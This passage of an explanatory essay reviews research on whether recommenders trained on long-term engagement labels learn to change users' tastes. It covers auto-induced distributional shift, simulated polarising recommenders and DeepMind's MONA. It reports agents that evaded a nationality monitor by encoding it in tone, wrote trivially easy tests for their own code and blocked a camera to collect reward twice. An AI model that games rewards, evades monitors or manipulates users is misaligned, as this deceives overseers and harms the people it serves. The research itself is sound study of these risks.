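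Several of the theory's premises are also undocumented, including that the logs cover every item in every state. Maystre and colleagues don't report how often the old policy recommended each eligible show to each kind of user. In Xu and colleagues' model, the auction always shows the advertisement with the highest score, so the logs contain alternatives only when bids or eligible advertisements change. Advertisers don't set their bids at random and may bid more for people who were already likely to buy, so the model could credit an advertisement with purchases that would have happened anyway.

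It is also unknown how complete the user records are. YouTube's live gain shows that the short-term ranker's inputs were good enough for one improvement, but they may still lack information that matters for later visits. Any gap could do more damage as the policy moves further from the one that produced the original data.

The tests are even less informative about how people affect one another. Meta's test, for instance, assumes that users don't, and doesn't check this. OneRec's main test covered 5 per cent of traffic and Meta's covered 2 per cent of users, too few to give video makers or advertisers much reason to change what they produce. A full launch would give them that reason, but would leave no large control group for measuring the effect.

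## Whether such systems are pushed to change their users

The published live tests of long-term recommenders report minutes, visits and purchases, which reveal little about whether a recommender changed what people want. Several researchers worry that a long label gives a recommender a reason to do so. Their argument has four steps:

1. People's tastes respond to what they see.
2. Some changes in taste raise later engagement.
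3. The label counts that later engagement.
4. Retraining therefore favours items that cause those changes.

Suppose Ana normally listens for 20 minutes a day. If the system recommends a gardening podcast, she listens for 20 minutes today and her tastes don't change, so the podcast's 60-day label is 1,200 minutes. If it recommends an angry political show, she listens for only 15 minutes today, but the show makes her want more like it, and she listens for 21 minutes on each of the other 59 days. Its label is 1,254 minutes. A ranker that maximises immediate minutes therefore picks the gardening podcast, while one that maximises minutes over 60 days picks the political show.

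A language course with the same figures would also score 1,254. The label records how much Ana listens, so it would be the same whether she was glad of the habit or regretted it. Companies adopt long-term labels partly to reward changes in users. For example, most of the value that Spotify's formula gives an unfamiliar show can come from the habit the show may start.

The third step depends on the label. A click label gives no credit for a change in taste that increases engagement next week. Spotify's label counts only listening to the recommended show, so a show gets no credit for making people more interested in similar shows. A label that adds up all listening in the app would give that credit.

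Even if all four steps hold, they establish only that an incentive exists, not that a learner acts on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it. Determining whether the behaviour harms anyone requires separate evidence about people.

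### Learners that should ignore later effects

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender can cause one by changing its readers' interests or by driving some readers away. Either change could raise its accuracy if the remaining readers are easier to predict. To find out whether learners designed to ignore such effects actually do so, the researchers built tests simple enough that a learner's behaviour should show whether it is responding to an incentive to cause these shifts.

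One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and costs a full point in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect, and a simple policy gradient learner did. In a second test, a learner could make one prediction worse to make a later one easier, but ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour.

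Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, changed the results. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing fifth of learners with copies of the best and randomly varies the copies' settings. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that has been cooperating has a higher reward when the interval ends, so it is kept rather than replaced.

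A company's A/B tests are an outer loop of this kind, but a much weaker one, because they compare a few versions, while population-based training copies every learned parameter of the winners. Users usually stay with the same version throughout a test, so a version that changes its users in the first week can benefit from the change in the second.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that its actions affect the environment that another learner faces next. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. An app would do the equivalent by reassigning users to versions every day. But that would also hide the benefits of a version that builds good habits, and companies run long tests to find such benefits.

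Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. The agent had no record of its previous action, so it kept a single average reward for each action. While it was mostly cooperating, it occasionally defected and earned 0.5, which slowly raised its average for defecting. Once that average exceeded the one for cooperating, the agent defected repeatedly, earned −0.5 each time, and soon went back to cooperating.

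A ranker that maximises immediate minutes could enter a similar cycle. Suppose the fresh-and-weary app doesn't record weariness and trains on old and new logs together. Solid items earned 6 minutes while everyone was fresh. After the app switches to bait, users become weary and bait earns 4 minutes, so bait's average eventually falls below 6 and the app returns to solid items. For a while, it then behaves like a system that optimises for users' recovery, although its label covers one period.

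Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In this simulation, showing a type of article always increases a reader's interest in it, and readers who like the top article come back more often. Readers' interests are therefore certain to change, so the researchers tested whether selection would increase that change. They ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, selecting for accuracy every ten steps.

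With selection, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also drifted faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders with selection caused more drift than those without it only if they were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Below that level, they caused less. Context swapping had worked in the simple tests but did not work well here.

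### The period that training rewards

These results show that a discount factor alone doesn't determine which consequences training rewards. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* separates two meanings of the word that people confuse. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that designers choose, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences, and designers have to work it out from the details of the training process.

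The incentivized episode for a greedy 60-day ranker is 60 days long, because the label includes 60 days of consequences, which therefore affect training. This is true even though a single recommendation looks like a complete episode, since the system does no planning beyond it. Retraining many times doesn't extend the incentivized episode much, as the earlier example of an item that reduces listening from day 61 onwards showed.

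Long A/B tests could extend the period over which a system is optimised, because they let the company choose versions based on their later effects. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection, including when researchers try several algorithms and keep the best, to exert much less pressure than direct training does.

Forecasts complicate the definition of the incentivized episode. Suppose engineers label today's recommendations with predicted listening in month six. Month six hasn't happened, so its events can't have influenced the training, and Carlsmith leaves such cases outside it. But he also notes that a perfect forecast would produce the same training as waiting for the outcome. A company that uses an accurate surrogate index as its label may therefore reward changes in users that increase listening long after the data ends.

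### Simulated users whose tastes can move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's taste as a direction on a circle, and an item gets more engagement the closer it is to that direction. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees and gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to serve well. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

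The researchers used the same learning algorithm to train one recommender for immediate engagement and another for engagement over the whole interaction. Besides engagement, they measured how well the chosen items would have suited the same users with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations:

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit to original tastes | Fit to tastes under random recommendations |
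|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced 31 per cent more engagement by pushing users' tastes towards one point, where they enjoyed items that would have had no value to them at the start. The short-term recommender pushed tastes towards the same point, but less strongly. Adding the two measures of fit to the training objective prevented most of the shift and reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent.

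Neither measure is a good standard for a real user. People change their minds for good reasons, and a system that tried to keep everyone's tastes the same would stop them from finding anything new. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat the measures as warnings that a shift needs investigation.

They also tried to predict the shifts from logs, as a company would have to do before launching a new policy. Their model of users correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty. But it overestimated the combined score across the three measures for the one without the penalty, predicting 8.91 when the true score was 6.33.

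The simulation shows that a long-term learner can find and act on this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which it would, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real recommenders would do the same.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a more elaborate strategy in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). Their recommender offers a user 30 political articles in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. Simulated users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own. The researchers based this rule on studies of social media users but greatly simplified it.

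A Q-learning agent was trained on five types of user, from strongly left to strongly right. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now much keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use this strategy on centrists because it couldn't polarise them. It treated types of user it hadn't been trained on in the same way.

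A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for ten articles and then used only the one with the best record, earned similar rewards without the polarising strategy. Even so, the Q-learning agent learned that strategy each time the researchers retrained it. An incentive can therefore shape what a learner does even when following it brings little extra reward.

The agent in this simulation learned with a long horizon, but a greedy recommender could find the polarising part of its strategy after a single retraining round. Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article shown raises the left-wing rate by 3 percentage points. The current policy shows 30 left-wing articles and averages 12 clicks. Showing one right-wing article first loses an average of 0.3 clicks on that article but adds 0.03 to each of the next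 29, or 0.87 in total. A label that counts all clicks to the end of the sequence includes that later gain.

With exact labels for every state, the next greedy policy shows ten right-wing articles and then twenty left-wing ones. It gets 15 clicks on average, the most that any policy can get from this user. One round of retraining is enough because each right-wing article increases the expected total number of clicks even if the incumbent policy chooses every article after it. A strategy whose early steps increase engagement only when later steps follow would need more planning depth, as in the habit app. A ranker that maximises immediate clicks would never show this user a right-wing article.

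Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish the incentive for user tampering from the behaviour itself. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward by influencing preferences that it doesn't directly observe. The system "exploits" it if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This definition is precise but very broad. An app that recommends a first language lesson because the lesson may create a taste for languages exploits user tampering by this standard. Judging whether a change is manipulative also requires considering how it came about and whether the person would endorse it.

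### Replacing outcomes with an overseer's forecast

If observed outcomes create the incentive, a designer might keep the greedy choice and change the label. This is the idea behind MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA*. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, add two quantities for each action and train the agent to maximise only their sum:

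$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\left[\,r(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)\,\right]$$

An action's score depends on its immediate reward and on an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. A long-term plan can still score highly, but only if its steps look sensible to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want, at least two of which work only together. In one experiment, an AI agent reviews loan applications. The agent first rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality always matches the correct decision, while cash flow matches it 70 per cent of the time.

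With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to evade the monitor. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

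MONA also prevented multi-step hacks in the other two experiments. Under ordinary training, a programming agent learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code, and an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice.

The researchers then changed where the approval came from in the loan task. A frozen copy of a model, one that received no further training, read the rewritten application and made the loan decision, and the agent's approval depended on the result. The hack returned even though the agent still optimised only one step, because it learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Greedy optimisation gives an agent no incentive to help itself at later steps, but in this setup it had an incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

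This arrangement is one step of policy improvement. If π is the frozen policy, the average reward after an action is the value of the next state under π, so the agent maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right] = Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

with any discounting included in V. Farquhar and colleagues prove that greedy choice on this sum earns at least as much reward as π, by the policy improvement theorem. They present the result as an advantage, because an agent trained this way can do better than one that imitates an expert. In the loan experiment the improvement came from using nationality. The theorem covers whatever the reward measures, including rewards that the designers would reject if they knew how the agent had earned them.

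A 60-day label has the same structure, with the incumbent policy in place of the frozen model and outcomes coming from real users. An item can score well because it puts people in a state where the incumbent's later recommendations keep them engaged for longer. Each retraining round then repeats the step from the new policy. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's authors, Filan makes the related point that approval equal to the Q-function would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning.

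Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who predicts how they themselves would finish the task after the agent's action. The next safest is an overseer who judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The least safe is playing out the whole task in the real world and calculating what ordinary reinforcement learning would. A 60-day listening total belongs near the least safe end of this ranking.

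A podcast company could move up the ranking by asking reviewers to forecast, without listening data, how much a show would benefit a particular kind of listener. The political show would then get credit for Ana's new appetite only if reviewers foresaw it and approved. The reviewers couldn't cover billions of items, and some shows would win approval just by sounding worthwhile. MONA doesn't prevent such single-step hacks, and the MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems.

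A statistical forecast of listening wouldn't have the same effect. In the interview, Lindner agrees that a prediction market can make the approval signal depend on outcomes again if its traders foresee a high reward and nobody objects to how it arises. A surrogate index has the same weakness, since it predicts engagement but includes no judgment of how that engagement arises.

### Would a real recommender learn to do this?

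A recommender can change its users' tastes without having an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues' short-term recommender shifted tastes too, and Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers drifted even without selection. If people come to like what they often see, a ranker that shows them what they already click on will strengthen those tastes as a side effect. Replacing a 60-day label with a click label would remove one incentive to change users, but the effect on how much they change is an empirical question.

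A longer label may also change users for the better. In the fresh-and-weary app, ranking for immediate minutes left everyone weary, while the long-term loop let them recover. At YouTube and Facebook, limiting low-quality material reduced engagement somewhat at first but raised it in the longer run. Whether users change for better or worse depends on which changes raise engagement within the label window. If people who learn a language listen more than people who become angry, the ranker will place the language course higher, but nothing in the mathematics of policy iteration guarantees that they do.

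Real labels may also be too noisy for a recommender to learn these strategies. If 60-day totals vary as much as in the earlier true-crime example, the app would need to recommend each show to about 4,000 randomly chosen users to detect the political show's 54-minute lead. A large app could do that easily. If the political show added only a tenth of a minute to each later day, its lead would shrink to 0.9 minutes, and the app would need about 14 million users per show.

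This limits what a recommender can learn about any single item, but a model can pool data from thousands of similar items. It may learn that angry political shows go with higher total engagement, without representing anger or changes in taste. A real system seems more likely to change its users this way than through the profiling and polarising sequence. Sequences whose steps increase engagement only in combination are harder to learn, as in the language course example.

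### Field experiments on feeds

The clearest recent evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

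Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions on current issues became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side didn't change.

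Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A recommendation can therefore have lasting effects by changing which accounts a person follows, as well as through any change in their tastes.

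This may help explain why earlier experiments found little effect. On Facebook and Instagram, researchers reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources in one study and to reshared posts in another. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that neither change reduced polarisation. Scimex notes that the earlier studies with Meta couldn't tell whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers switched it off.

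The X experiment supports the first step of the argument, that what people see can change them. It doesn't show that the ranker learned to change opinions because doing so raised engagement. The ranking code that X published in 2026 predicts only immediate responses to posts. If the 2023 system was similar, it changed people's opinions without any long-term incentive to do so.

Other researchers have altered feeds from outside the platforms. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved those posts up or down participants' feeds. This changed participants' feelings towards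 the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods with 9,386 people on three platforms over six months. Polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the same team, describes as a small change. The alternative feeds didn't make people use the platforms less. This is some evidence against the second step of the argument, at least for polarisation, because if hostility towards the other party were a major source of engagement, a feed that reduced it should also have reduced engagement. But the fall in polarisation was so small that any loss of engagement could have been too small to detect.

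None of these experiments compared a short label with a long one. YouTube's SlateQ test did, but its published results cover engagement, not users' tastes. A better test would survey people's interests and opinions, randomly assign them to a ranker trained on one label or the other for several months, and then give everyone the same feed for a while. If the groups' interests or opinions still differed after that, it would show that the choice of label had changed people. Researchers would also need to ask users whether they welcomed the change.
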